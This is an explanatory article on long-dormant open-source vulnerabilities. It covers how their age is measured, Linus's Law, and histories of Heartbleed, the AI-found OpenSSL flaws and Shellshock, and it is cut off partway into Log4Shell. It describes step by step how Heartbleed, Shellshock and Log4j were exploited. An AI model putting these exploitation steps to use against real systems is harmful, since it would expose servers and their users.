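# Long-dormant vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software

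## What a dormant vulnerability is and how its age is measured

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do harm, such as by reading other people's passwords or taking control of their computers. It is called dormant (or latent) while it is present in released software and nobody has recognised and reported it. Some vulnerabilities have stayed dormant for decades. The best-known cases come from open-source software, where millions of systems ran the faulty code and anyone could have read it.

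Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a language such as C or Java that other programmers can read and a computer can run after translation. Many companies keep their source code secret, but an open-source project publishes it under a licence that lets anyone read, copy and change it. The standard example is Linux, the core of the operating system on Android phones and most web servers. Large projects receive changes from thousands of people, so each project has maintainers who decide which changes to accept. Someone other than the author usually reads a proposed change first, which is called code review. An accepted change joins the project's history as a commit, a record of the change, its date and its author. Anyone who finds a vulnerability can search the commits to see who wrote the faulty code and when, and without that record its age would be mostly guesswork.

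Automated tools give human readers some help. Static analysis tools check source code for errors without running it. Fuzzing tools run the program on huge numbers of generated inputs, most of them garbage, and watch for crashes. According to Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, open-source projects widely adopted modern fuzzing tools from around 2016, and by the time the paper was written, developers had fixed more than 3,000 Linux bugs found by one such tool.

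Once a vulnerability becomes public, it normally gets an entry in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, with a number such as CVE-2019-10207. Software companies, open-source projects and research groups are among the organisations that assign the numbers. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), they should look for a weakness that someone can exploit with "a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability", meaning that secrets leak, data changes or a service stops working. The catalogue is growing fast. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) projected about 65,600 new entries for the year, about 50% more than the February forecast. But the catalogue includes only flaws that have stopped being dormant, and nobody has a list of the others.

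### Why heavy use need not reveal a vulnerability

A bug is any error in a program, and most bugs have nothing to do with security. Engineers distinguish the fault, which is the mistake in the code, from the failure, which is the wrong behaviour that somebody can see. A fault stays latent until something activates it (Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026, *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*). Normal use activates ordinary bugs. If the print button crashes a word processor, the first person who tries to print will notice and complain.

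In *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (1997) compared a word processor's print function with a safe. If the word processor prints, the print function works, but a safe that opens to the right combination may still be easy for a safecracker to open. He concluded that no amount of general beta testing (letting ordinary users try a program before its release) will reveal a security flaw. That is too strong if taken literally, since users sometimes hit a crash that turns out to be caused by a vulnerability, but the reasoning is sound. Users check whether a program does what it should, and a vulnerability is usually something extra that the program also does when given particular input.

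Having many users does little to expose these vulnerabilities. Suppose a web form works unless someone enters a name longer than 60,000 characters. A billion people can fill it in without trouble because nobody has a name that long, so they are all in effect repeating the same test. An attacker looking for flaws will soon try a longer name.

Cotroneo and colleagues compared about 7,000 bugs that surfaced only after release with the same number that developers had caught earlier, all from open-source projects in C, C++ and Java. The late ones were concentrated in older code that programmers had changed often. Earlier studies that they review found that such bugs tend to appear only under specific conditions. However, the comparison covered bugs in general, not just vulnerabilities, and somebody eventually noticed every one of them, so the sample is weak evidence about flaws that cause no visible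 trouble.

Experts can also examine a vulnerability and mistake it for an ordinary bug. *Security impact ratings considered harmful* (2009) describes a case in sudo, a program that lets chosen users run commands with extra privileges. In February 2001, sudo's developers released a fix for a bug that could make it crash. The bug changed a single byte of memory, then immediately restored it, and after a detailed analysis the security expert Florian Weimer called an attack "highly unlikely". By November, a working attack was public. People had found and fixed the flaw before they understood that it was a vulnerability, and anyone who had skipped the update as unimportant was still exposed.

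### From introduction to patch

Alexopoulos and colleagues set out the life cycle of a vulnerability in five events:

1. A programmer introduces the flaw, nearly always by accident, in a commit that the project accepts.
2. Somebody finds it.
3. Somebody discloses it to the public.
4. The maintainers publish a fix, which is another commit.
5. Users install the corrected version, until the last affected machine has the patch.

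The finder at the second step may be a researcher, a maintainer or a criminal. If a criminal keeps the flaw secret, the public has no defence until someone else finds it independently, which is called rediscovery. An honest finder usually tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to prepare a fix, so that they can release it when the flaw is disclosed.

Real cases often depart from this order. For *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects*, Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) selected vulnerabilities that first appeared in a project's records at least a year before official disclosure, and studied 94 of them by hand. Maintainers fixed six of the 94 only after disclosure. They fixed another six before anybody reported a vulnerability, apparently without telling users that the fix concerned security. The median time to a fix was 9 days, and the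 median time to disclosure was 619. These delays are not typical, because the study deliberately selected slow cases, which made up about 15% of the roughly 21,000 it started from.

The most important measure for a dormant vulnerability is its code lifetime, the time from the commit that introduced the flaw to the commit that fixed it. Code lifetime excludes the months or years that users may take to install the patch, but it includes any time between discovery and repair, when someone already knew about the flaw. Including this time usually makes little difference, because a repair that takes weeks is short compared with the average code lifetime, which Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated at around four years.

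One vulnerability can have several introducing commits and several fixes. CVE-2019-10207, for example, is a missing check in the Linux Bluetooth code of several manufacturers, introduced by five commits over eight years. Alexopoulos and colleagues measure a vulnerability's lifetime from the first introducing commit to the last fix, even if the flaw was absent for part of that time. In another Linux case, a programmer introduced a flaw in 2015, somebody removed it about a year later while tidying up the code, and a new feature brought it back six months after that. They count those six months because many users run "stable" versions, which receive only critical fixes. Nobody had marked the tidying-up as critical, so those users had the flaw throughout. That seems fair, but the rule tends to give longer lifetimes.

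### Disputed starting dates

Suppose that in 2005 a programmer writes code that copies a user's name into a space in memory with room for 64 characters, without checking the name's length. This is sloppy but harmless, because the only part of the program that uses the code first cuts every name to 32 characters. In 2015 a second programmer adds a feature that passes names from the internet to the old code without shortening them. A stranger can now send a 5,000-character name that overruns the space and overwrites adjacent memory, and a skilled attacker can use this to take control of the machine. In 2025 a researcher notices the flaw, and the maintainers add a length check to the code from 2005.

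The mistake is twenty years old, but it has been exploitable for only ten, so a reviewer looking for a way to attack the program in 2010 would have been right to find none. Alexopoulos and colleagues would probably count twenty years, since the 2005 commit contributed to the flaw. Someone who wants to know how long attackers could have exploited it should count ten. The 2015 commit could plausibly have passed code review, because nothing in it looks wrong to a reader who doesn't go back and check the old lines.

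The example is invented, but developers have reason to worry that later changes could make a harmless bug exploitable. *Chaff Bugs* (2018) proposed adding harmless bugs to programs to waste attackers' time, but it planned to keep them out of the source code that developers work on, partly because of this risk.

Some bugs, called "extrinsic", have a cause outside the project's own history, so no commit introduced them. *How Bugs Are Born*, by Rodríguez-Pérez, Robles and colleagues, describes a case from the search software ElasticSearch, which could download add-ons from the code-hosting site GitHub. About seven months after a programmer wrote the relevant lines, GitHub changed its interface, and the previously correct code stopped working. In *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!*, Rodríguez-Pérez, Nagappan and Robles (2021) manually reviewed 1,880 bug reports from the cloud-computing project OpenStack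 and classified 11.3% as extrinsic. The share among vulnerabilities could be quite different.

Even when a particular commit introduced the flaw, someone still has to find it. Public notices about a vulnerability often link to the fix but typically not to that commit, as Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits*. The usual automatic method takes the lines that the fix deleted or replaced and looks up which earlier commit last changed them. It would find nothing in the example above, because the maintainers only added a check. It can also pick the wrong line. Qi and colleagues show a fix to ksmbd, a file-sharing component of Linux, in which the developers added a length condition to an existing test. The method picks the old test, but the dangerous statement is further down, where the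 program first uses the unchecked length.

In *How Bugs Are Born*, Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues tested four versions of the method on bugs whose origins they had worked out by hand, and the share of true positives never exceeded 63%. Official records contain errors too. Qi and colleagues used their own improved method to check the affected program versions listed in the US National Vulnerability Database. They reported 16 mistakes, and the database's staff confirmed and corrected all of them.

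Some flaws in old projects also predate the available commit history. Linux's current history begins with a single commit containing all the earlier code. Alexopoulos and colleagues excluded flaws traced to that commit from their hand-checked data because its date would have made them look younger than they were. These problems make an automatically assigned date rather weak evidence of any single flaw's age. For the famous cases, people have usually checked the history by hand.

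### "Given enough eyeballs"

The classic argument that open-source flaws should not last long comes from an essay that the programmer Eric Raymond first presented in 1997. In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, he argued that, with enough beta-testers and co-developers, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone." His shorter version, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," became a slogan. He named it Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux.

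Raymond openly made his claim conditional. He had in mind "a thousand eager co-developers pounding on every single new release", people who volunteered because they used the software and cared how it worked. He argued that more users find more bugs because each one stresses the program differently and brings different tools to the problem. Torvalds corrected him, saying that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge.

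The law implies that if enough people look at the code, dormant vulnerabilities should have a high discovery rate and short code lifetimes. The discovery rate is the chance per year that somebody finds a given vulnerability. Raymond's evidence doesn't show that this rate is high. He pointed to Linux machines that ran for months or years without a crash, which suggests that few crashing bugs remained, but a machine with a dormant vulnerability can also run for years without crashing. His reason why more users help also fails for the web form with the 60,000-character limit, where a billion users all stress the program in the same way. The law then depends on many people reading the code, and being free to read it doesn't mean that they do. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, rejected the idea in *Open Source Quality Challenge Redux* (2014), a blog post from the week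 in April when the Heartbleed flaw became public. He wrote that the notion of open source as inherently more secure "needs to be squashed".

A long-dormant flaw can't by itself disprove Linus's law, which holds that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", because too few people may have been looking at the code. Evidence on this comes from the histories of particular flaws, which sometimes show who was looking, and from experiments that count how many flaws reviewers catch in faulty code.

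These cases also serve as base rates, which are records of how often or how long something happens across a class of cases. They give a starting estimate for how long errors in the output of AI systems might last. Cotroneo and colleagues argue that developers need a baseline from human-written software before they can judge what escapes testing as AI writes more of the code, and the same reasoning extends to other AI work that people rely on without checking every line. If errors lasted for years in code that anyone could read, errors in AI output may also go uncorrected for a long time, even when no system is trying to hide them. Software errors are in some ways easy to catch, since testers can run the program and companies pay outsiders to find flaws. Much AI output gets no such attention, so its errors may last longer than the estimate suggests. However, an estimate based only on the famous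 cases would be too long, because they are famous for how long they lasted. Averages over thousands of flaws correct for this, but they still leave out every flaw that nobody has found yet.

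## Heartbleed, a missing length check in OpenSSL

When a browser shows a padlock beside a web address, it is encrypting its traffic with the website under a standard called TLS (Transport Layer Security). Encryption code is hard to write well, so few websites write their own. Many use OpenSSL, an open-source library of ready-made code that other programs can call. It dates from 1998, and by 2014 the popular web servers Apache and Nginx both used it. That April, OpenSSL's developers announced that strangers could read the memory of machines running recent versions, and had been able to for two years. The flaw became known as Heartbleed. It is an obvious example to cite against Linus's law, because the code was public, a large share of the web ran it, and the mistake was simple.

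### How a false length exposed memory

A heartbeat is a short message that lets either end of a TLS connection check that the other is still there. One side sends some data and the other sends the same data back. According to *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014), the request consists of one byte for the message type, two bytes giving the length of the data, the data itself, and at least 16 bytes of random padding. Each letter takes one byte, so a request containing the word "moss" should give the length as 4.

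An attacker could give any length up to 65,535. Suppose the attacker sends "moss" and gives its length as 20,000:

1. The server stores the message in memory, near other data that the program has handled recently.
2. OpenSSL reads the stated length and sets aside room for a reply of that size.
3. It copies 20,000 bytes into the reply, starting at the "m". The first 4 are "moss", the next 16 are the padding, and the other 19,980 are whatever lies beyond the end of the message.
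4. The server sends the reply to the attacker.

The attacker couldn't choose which memory came back, but could repeat the request as often as they liked, and the contents kept changing as the server dealt with other visitors. Ordinary server logs didn't record the requests. Lecture notes from NYU list passwords, user names and private keys among the things that could leak. A private key is the secret number a website uses to prove its identity, so a thief who has it can impersonate the site. To find out whether keys really leaked, the internet company Cloudflare challenged the public to steal one from a server, and people succeeded by collecting leaked memory and testing every stretch of the right length. A malicious server could also use the flaw to read the memory of a visitor's program, if that program used OpenSSL.

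The fix added a check that compares the stated length with the actual size of the message and discards the message if the stated length is too large. The published standard for heartbeats already required this.

### From commit to disclosure

Robin Seggelmann, a German doctoral student who had helped write the heartbeat standard, wrote the code. Stephen Henson, one of OpenSSL's core developers, reviewed it and added it to the project on 31 December 2011. The commit lists no other reviewer. OpenSSL released the code in version 1.0.1 on 14 March 2012.

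Hardly anyone needed the heartbeat feature. Its designers intended it for a variant of TLS whose connections have no other way to check that the other end is still there. Ordinary web connections already have one. But OpenSSL turned heartbeats on by default, and Durumeric and colleagues point out that no setting turned them off, so administrators who didn't want them had to rebuild OpenSSL from its source code. Some sites avoided the bug only because they were still running an older version.

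Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, found the flaw in March 2014 while auditing OpenSSL's code line by line. The sequence after that, again from Durumeric and colleagues, was untidy:

| Date (2014) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 March | Mehta finds the flaw, and Google patches its own servers |
| 31 March | Cloudflare learns of it privately |
| 1 April | Google tells OpenSSL's core team |
| 2 April | The Finnish security firm Codenomicon finds it independently |
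| 3 April | Codenomicon tells Finland's national cyber security centre |
| 5 April | Codenomicon buys the web address heartbleed.com |
| 7 April | The Finnish centre tells OpenSSL, which publishes the fix the same day |

Cloudflare knew about Heartbleed a day before OpenSSL's maintainers did. When the maintainers learned that two groups had found the flaw independently, they decided to release the fix, because a flaw that two groups have found probably won't stay secret. Red Hat, Debian and a few other Linux distributors had less than a day's warning, and Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper had none.

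Heartbleed is famous for the damage it could do rather than for its age. The vulnerable code was fixed about two years and three months after it was committed, well short of the average lifetime of around four years that Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated.

Nobody reported the flaw for more than two years, and then two parties found it within twelve days. That would be quite a coincidence if the discovery rate had been constant and low. More likely, researchers had started paying more attention to TLS software. Serious flaws in other TLS software, including Apple's, had come to light in the preceding weeks, and Mehta gave them as a reason for his audit. The discovery rate is therefore hard to express as a single number, because it depends on whether skilled people have a reason to look.

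### Why nobody noticed earlier

Every line that Seggelmann added is sensible, but a length check is missing. A reviewer could notice this only by asking where the length came from and whether the sender could have made it up. The variable that held the stated length was misleadingly named "payload", which suggests the data rather than a number the sender supplied. Still, Mehta found the flaw by reading the code, so a careful reader could catch it. How many people had read those lines before him is unknown, but the commit records only two, the author and the reviewer.

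Ordinary testing was unlikely to catch the flaw. A programmer testing the heartbeat feature would send a heartbeat and check that the same data came back, and it did. Heartbeats were rarely used in practice, and normal use didn't expose the flaw because correctly written software states the right length. To catch it, someone had to send a message that overstated its length and check that the server ignored it. The standard required servers to ignore such messages, so a tester working through it clause by clause would have had reason to write that test.

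Static analysis tools also missed the flaw, including the commercial analyser that Coverity used to scan many open-source projects. Coverity's co-founder Andy Chou explained in a blog post that April that the tool had not identified the length as coming from outside the program. OpenSSL passes incoming data through several layers of its own structures, and the tool failed to trace the length through them. Reporting every copy whose length an analyser can't account for would produce too many false alarms, so its makers design it not to report doubtful cases.

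Numbers travel over the internet with their bytes in the opposite order from the one most processors use, so a program usually has to swap the bytes of a number it receives from the network. Coverity's engineers then told the analyser to treat any byte-swapped number as potentially hostile, and it reported Heartbleed. The rule is clever and fairly general, but the engineers thought of it only after they knew about the bug, although the code and the analyser had both existed before.

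Fuzzing had a different problem. A fuzzer detects bugs by the crashes they cause, and reading too far usually doesn't cause one, because the neighbouring memory belongs to the same program. The server just sends a longer reply. A tool called AddressSanitizer solves this by stopping a program as soon as it reads outside the memory it should be using. In 2015 the journalist Hanno Böck combined it with a free fuzzer, American Fuzzy Lop, and found Heartbleed in the old version of OpenSSL in about six hours.

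Böck's experiment is the best evidence that the flaw could have been found with little effort. He did have some advantage, since he knew that a flaw existed and roughly which part of the client-server exchange to feed to the fuzzer. Also, AddressSanitizer only came out in 2012, and American Fuzzy Lop in late 2013, a few months before the disclosure. Even so, for much of the time the flaw existed, any large company that relied on OpenSSL could have obtained the technology. Codenomicon sold fuzzing tools, and its engineers came across Heartbleed while improving one of them.

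### Exposure, patching and attacks

Durumeric and colleagues estimated that between 24% and about 55% of popular websites offering encrypted connections were vulnerable before the disclosure. Nobody had counted them at the time, and many large sites patched within hours, so the estimate relies on a scan of the million most popular websites two days after the announcement. About 60% of those offering encrypted connections accepted heartbeats, and 91% of these ran web server software known to be affected, which gives the upper limit. The lower limit counts only sites that ran affected server software and supported two newer versions of TLS, which OpenSSL had introduced in the same release as heartbeats. Among the 100 most popular sites, at least 44 had been vulnerable, including Google, Wikipedia and Netflix.

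The biggest sites patched quickly. All but 5 of the top 100 were safe after 22 hours, and all of the top 500 were after 48. At that point 11% of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable, as were about 2 million servers across the internet. Patching slowed sharply after two weeks, and in early June about 3% of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable. The systems that were slow to be patched included equipment that few people think of as running OpenSSL, such as printers, security cameras and a sales system for pizza shops.

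These figures are slight underestimates because the researchers' scanner had a bug. It marked each server as safe by default, so it recorded a server as safe if the test timed out. The researchers worked out that the scanner missed between 6.5% and 10.5% of vulnerable machines.

Three weeks after the disclosure, researchers began notifying the operators of about 150,000 machines that were still vulnerable. They sent the messages in two waves so that they could compare operators who had been notified with those who had not. Notified operators were 47% more likely to patch. Apparently, many of the others had not heard about the bug or had not realised that it affected them.

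Patching didn't protect a private key that had already been stolen, so a site whose key might have leaked also had to create a new key, get a new certificate (the document that ties the key to the site's name), and have the old certificate cancelled. Of the sites that were still vulnerable after two days, only 10% replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those kept the same private key, so the new certificate didn't protect them if that key had been stolen. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations* (2014) looked at Extended Validation certificates, for which the issuer checks the owner's identity more strictly. Weeks after the disclosure, site owners had not replaced 67% of the vulnerable certificates of this type and had not cancelled 88%.

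It is not known whether anyone exploited Heartbleed before its disclosure in April 2014. Durumeric and colleagues searched recorded network traffic from four sites and found no attacks before the disclosure. After it, they found attempts from almost 700 sources, the first within 24 hours. This is good evidence against widespread earlier attacks by criminals, who tend to attack indiscriminately. It is much weaker evidence against attacks by an intelligence agency on a few chosen targets, because such an agency would have had no particular reason to attack those four sites. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that April that the US National Security Agency had known of the flaw for years, which the agency denied.

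### Money and staff

OpenSSL had little funding in 2014, even though wealthy companies used it. Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation that handled the project's money, wrote shortly after the disclosure that the foundation typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. It earned more from contracts, though always less than $1 million a year, and companies paid for features and support, not for review of existing code. Henson, who had reviewed the heartbeat commit, was the only developer working on OpenSSL full time.

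Within weeks the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund to which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon and other technology companies each promised $100,000 a year for three years. Part of the money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* (Caswell, 2026) also describes a rise in investment after Heartbleed, and worries that companies are starting to forget the lesson. As OpenSSL's executive director, Matt Caswell is well placed to know about this investment, but he also has an interest in increasing it.

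It is harder to say whether the money changed how people found flaws. Paid staff could answer reports and clean up old code, which volunteers had struggled to do in their evenings. But an important change in searching came from automation. At the end of 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously runs fuzzers on open-source projects. In 2017 it found that OpenSSL code from 2006 read one byte too far. The flaw was minor, but it had been introduced five years before Heartbleed and had remained despite all the attention Heartbleed brought.

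Other old flaws outlasted the fuzzers too.

### The flaws that AI found in 2025 and 2026

AISLE, a security company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, applied it to OpenSSL in August 2025. That autumn, AISLE (2025) reported that it had found three of the four OpenSSL vulnerabilities given CVE numbers so far that year. On 27 January 2026 OpenSSL released fixes for twelve more, and AISLE (2026) announced that it had found all of them. In a statement quoted in Schneier's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026), the company put its total at 15, including 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws with 2025 CVE numbers.

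The project's own records support the main claim, which comes from a company that sells such a tool and has reason to advertise it. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, a public list of flaws and their finders, credits two AISLE researchers and a third person from another organisation with the January flaw CVE-2025-11187, so AISLE shares credit for at least one of the twelve.

Some of the January flaws dated back to 1998, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws*. That made them about as old as OpenSSL, and roughly twelve times as old as Heartbleed was when it was discovered. Neither the audits that followed Heartbleed nor years of continuous fuzzing had found them.

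Most of the twelve flaws were not serious. heise's *OpenSSL*, a report from the German technology news site, explains that ten had a low rating and that attackers could use them mainly to make a program stop working. It mentions older versions of OpenSSL only in connection with the low-rated flaws, which suggests that the flaws from 1998 were among these ten. The worst of the twelve could let an attacker run their own code, and it seems to have been in newer code. If so, the oldest flaws were mild, and their age is less alarming than it sounds, because a researcher looking for serious flaws might have passed them over.

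CVE-2025-11187, the flaw with three finders, received a moderate rating. *OpenSSL Security Advisory* (Mraz, 2026) describes it as missing validation of values in a PKCS#12 file, a format for storing keys and certificates. A file with bad values could make OpenSSL write past the end of a block of memory. As with Heartbleed, the programmers had used values from an outsider without checking them. The flaw affected only versions from 3.4 on. When 3.4 came out in October 2024, OpenSSL already had paid staff and fuzzing, and its developers knew about Heartbleed, but the release still lacked the check.

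In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Stanislav Fort, AISLE's chief scientist, called the flaws the company found "previously inaccessible to any kind of machine". Years of fuzzing had failed to find them, which gives his claim some support. But people could have said the same of Heartbleed and static analysis in early April 2014, and by the end of that month Coverity's engineers had devised a rule that caught it. Nobody seems to have made a similar effort with the 2026 flaws. Until someone does, it is safer to say that existing tools, as people had set them up, did not find them.

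The discoveries continued after January. At the end of September 2026, OpenSSL's developers patched roughly another dozen vulnerabilities, as Kovacs reported in *High-Severity Vulnerabilities Patched in OpenSSL, WolfSSL* (2026). Caswell counts 43 reports that led to a published CVE over the twelve months to early October. A year earlier, AISLE had boasted of finding three out of four. Most of these flaws were probably there all along, since OpenSSL's code is unlikely to have suddenly become ten times worse. The low counts of earlier years therefore reflected how hard people had searched more than how few flaws were left.

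### The load on the maintainers

The 43 came from a little over 400 vulnerability reports that the project received in twelve months, so roughly nine in ten reports led to no CVE. Some of those were wrong, and others described something the developers already knew about or a real error with little effect on security. OpenSSL's security address received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and, Caswell writes, as many as 70 a month by autumn 2026.

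Checking a wrong report takes about as much expert time as checking a right one, and sometimes more. An engineer can confirm a flaw by making the program misbehave once, but to dismiss a report, the engineer has to be satisfied that no input could trigger the flaw, which can mean tracing every path through the code that leads to it. If each report takes half a day on average, which is a guess and perhaps a low one, 70 reports take 35 working days. That is more than a month's work for one and a half engineers, before anyone has written or tested a fix.

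On 20 October 2026, Axios reported that AI bug reports were overwhelming OpenSSL's maintainers. A day later, Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, pointed to the same weakness across the internet, which depends heavily on open-source software maintained by volunteers. Caswell argues that the cost of searching for bugs has fallen while the number of people who can judge the results has barely grown. He wants the businesses that rely on OpenSSL to pay for more of these people, and cites as a model Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body that has supported the OpenSSL Foundation.

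OpenSSL is better off than many projects, partly because of Heartbleed. heise's *Comment*, a 2026 opinion piece, describes the situation at curl, a very widely used program for transferring data. curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, calls the large number of incoming reports a "tsunami". He is almost envious of projects that gained attention and money from disasters, and curl has never had a disaster on that scale.

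Some maintainers no longer accept AI-generated security reports, according to *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice* (Otto, 2026). That is understandable when most reports are worthless and one person has to read them all. But if OpenSSL had applied such a rule to AISLE in 2025, it would have rejected reports of nearly every OpenSSL vulnerability that received a CVE number that year.

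## Shellshock and Log4Shell, intended features that became security holes

Shellshock and Log4Shell came from features that people had requested or added on purpose, whereas Heartbleed was a coding mistake. Shellshock, in the Bash command shell, went unreported for 25 years, and Log4Shell, in the Java library Log4j, for eight. In both cases, the program treated text from an untrusted source as instructions.

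### How Bash came to run strangers' text

A shell is a program that reads commands and runs them. Bash, which Brian Fox began writing in 1987, is the usual shell on many Linux systems. It also runs scripts, which are files of commands, and these often start other programs, including more copies of Bash. A program that starts another one passes it environment variables, which are named pieces of text, such as `LANG=en` for the user's language.

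Bash users can also define functions, which are lists of commands with a name. On 5 August 1989 Fox added a way to pass functions from one copy of Bash to the next. Environment variables can only hold text, so the first copy had to write the function out as text and the second had to turn it back into a function. Suppose a user has defined a function called `greet` that prints "hello":

1. The first copy of Bash stores the function in a variable, as `greet=() { echo hello; }`.
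2. The second copy goes through all its variables when it starts, looking for values that begin with `() {`.
3. When it finds one, it replaces the equals sign with a space. The result, `greet () { echo hello; }`, is the normal way to define a function in Bash.
4. It runs that line as a command, and the function exists again.

Stéphane Chazelas, who discovered the flaw, called this code "very simple" in *Shellshock timeline* (2014), a message to a security mailing list. The code was too simple, because Bash didn't stop at the function's closing bracket. Bash defined the function and then ran any command that someone had added after the bracket.

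In 1989 this was harmless, because there were no websites yet and the person who set the environment variables was usually the person running Bash, who could have typed the command anyway. Wheeler (2014) points out in *Shellshock* that anyone who can freely set a program's variables can take control of it in other ways, for instance by changing the variable that lists where to look for programs.

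CGI (Common Gateway Interface), introduced in the 1990s, is a standard way for a web server to pass a visitor's request to another program. It puts the details of the request into environment variables, including text that the visitor's browser supplies, such as the browser's name. Programs normally ignore any variable whose name they don't recognise, which made this look safe, but Bash checked the contents of every variable. If the web server used Bash to handle the request, a visitor could replace the browser's name with a function definition followed by a command, and the server would run the command.

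The Shellshock flaw was in Bash's code for 25 years. Strangers could have exploited it over the web for only about 20 of those years, and no change to Bash had made that possible.

Debian and Ubuntu escaped most of the danger by luck. They had switched to a shell called dash for running scripts, mainly because it was faster. Dash, which has about 14,000 lines of code to Bash's 116,000, was not vulnerable.

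### One discovery, then five more

Chazelas found the flaw on the morning of 12 September 2014. In July he had found another flaw involving environment variables, in a basic Linux library. Thinking about it reminded him that Bash could export functions, a feature few people knew about, and he wondered how it worked. He guessed that the programmer might have done it in the simplest way, in which case it was "a big security hole". In *Stéphane Chazelas* (2014), a reply to a question from Wheeler, he wrote that he had neither read Bash's code nor seen an attack.

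He reported it the same day to Chet Ramey, by then Bash's lead developer, and to the security teams of several Linux distributors. They kept it secret for twelve days while Ramey prepared a fix, which made Bash stop at the end of the function definition. They announced the flaw and released the fix on 24 September.

The fix was not enough, because Bash still read every variable that began with `() {`. Strangers could therefore send text to its parser, the part that works out what a command means, and nobody had written the parser to withstand hostile input. About seven hours after the announcement, Tavis Ormandy of Google posted a parser bug that got past the fix. Researchers soon found four more, which brought the total to six CVE entries. Michal Zalewski found two of them with American Fuzzy Lop, the fuzzer that Böck later used on Heartbleed. Meanwhile, attackers used Shellshock to build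 a network of hijacked machines, which they then used to attack the US Department of Defense.

Florian Weimer of Red Hat, who in 2001 had doubted that anyone could exploit the sudo bug, proposed a better repair. Bash would look for functions only in variables whose names began with `BASH_FUNC_`. A web visitor can choose the contents of some variables but not their names. Ramey adopted a version of this on 27 September, after which the remaining parser bugs mattered little for security.

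### Attention or difficulty?

Shellshock may have lasted 25 years partly because nobody was looking for such flaws in Bash. Once people looked, they found five more in about a week, partly with a free tool. Zalewski remarked that before the discovery, auditing Bash would have seemed about as worthwhile as auditing `uname`, a tiny program that prints the name of the operating system. Neither he nor Wheeler, who had used Bash daily since around 1995, had known that it could import functions.

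However, the five later flaws are weak evidence about the original one. A fuzzer can find parser bugs once somebody has decided that the parser matters. A tester who found one of them in 2005 would probably have reported it as an ordinary bug, because as far as anyone knew, only the user's own text reached the parser. Chazelas discovered that strangers' text reached it too. A fuzzer wouldn't have helped much with that, because Bash is designed to run commands and doesn't crash when it runs an extra one.

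Wheeler concludes that flaws like Shellshock are much harder to detect than other kinds, and considers this a major reason Shellshock lasted so long. That is a little hard to reconcile with Chazelas's account of working out the flaw by thinking about a feature he partly remembered. Fox had also described the mechanism in a public post in September 1989, including the characters that trigger it. Kobrin, in *Shellshock timeline*, pointed to the post 25 years later and called the feature "a vulnerability in disguise". But Bash's manual explained only that functions could be exported, and Wheeler thinks a precise description there would probably have led someone to the flaw much sooner.

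Finding Shellshock took someone who knew about an obscure feature, knew that web servers put visitors' text into environment variables, and connected the two. None of that is difficult for an expert, so the bug seems to have survived mainly through lack of attention. This is only a judgement, because nobody knows how many people had examined the feature and seen nothing wrong.

The incomplete fix is better evidence for Linus's Law, because we know roughly who was looking. Ramey and a few security teams had twelve days with the flaw before they published. About two and a half hours later, outsiders pointed out that Bash was still importing functions from ordinary variables. The insiders may have known this and underestimated the risk, but public scrutiny still improved the repair quickly, though this was after Chazelas had told everyone where to look.

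### How Log4j turned a log entry into an attack

Most programs keep a log, a running record of events such as "login failed for user anna". Log4j is a library that writes logs for programs written in Java. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. Developers have built Log4j into thousands of other software packages.

Log4j had a feature called lookups, which replaced a marked piece of text with a value. Apache's *Only allow lookups in message, not in parameters*, a change request for the project, gives a harmless example in which a user registered as `${java:os}` and the program logged the name. The log should have contained those characters, but Log4j wrote "Mac OS X 10.16" and some processor details because it treated the name as an instruction to look up the operating system.

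Another type of lookup used JNDI (the Java Naming and Directory Interface), which Java programs use to fetch things by name from a directory server. A company might keep its staff list on such a server. JNDI can fetch Java objects as well as text, and the server's reply can refer to code at another address that Java needs in order to build the object. An attacker could exploit this as follows:

1. The attacker types a JNDI lookup into a field that the program is likely to log, such as the user name on a login page. The lookup gives the address of the attacker's own server.
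2. The login fails, and the program logs the name.
3. Log4j recognises the lookup and contacts the attacker's server.
4. The server replies with a reference to a piece of Java code that the attacker has written.
5. Java downloads the code and runs it.

The attacker needed no password and no help from anyone inside. Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database gave the flaw a severity score of 10 out of 10.

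### From a feature request to an emergency

On 17 July 2013 a Log4j user named Woonsan Ko asked on the project's mailing list about JNDI lookups. He wanted a separate log file for each of his web applications, and Log4j could use JNDI to identify which application was writing. *Lookup support for JNDI resources?* (2013) records his exchange with Ralph Goers, a maintainer, who said the feature should be easy to add and invited him to supply the code. Ko did, and the Log4j team reviewed and added it the next day.

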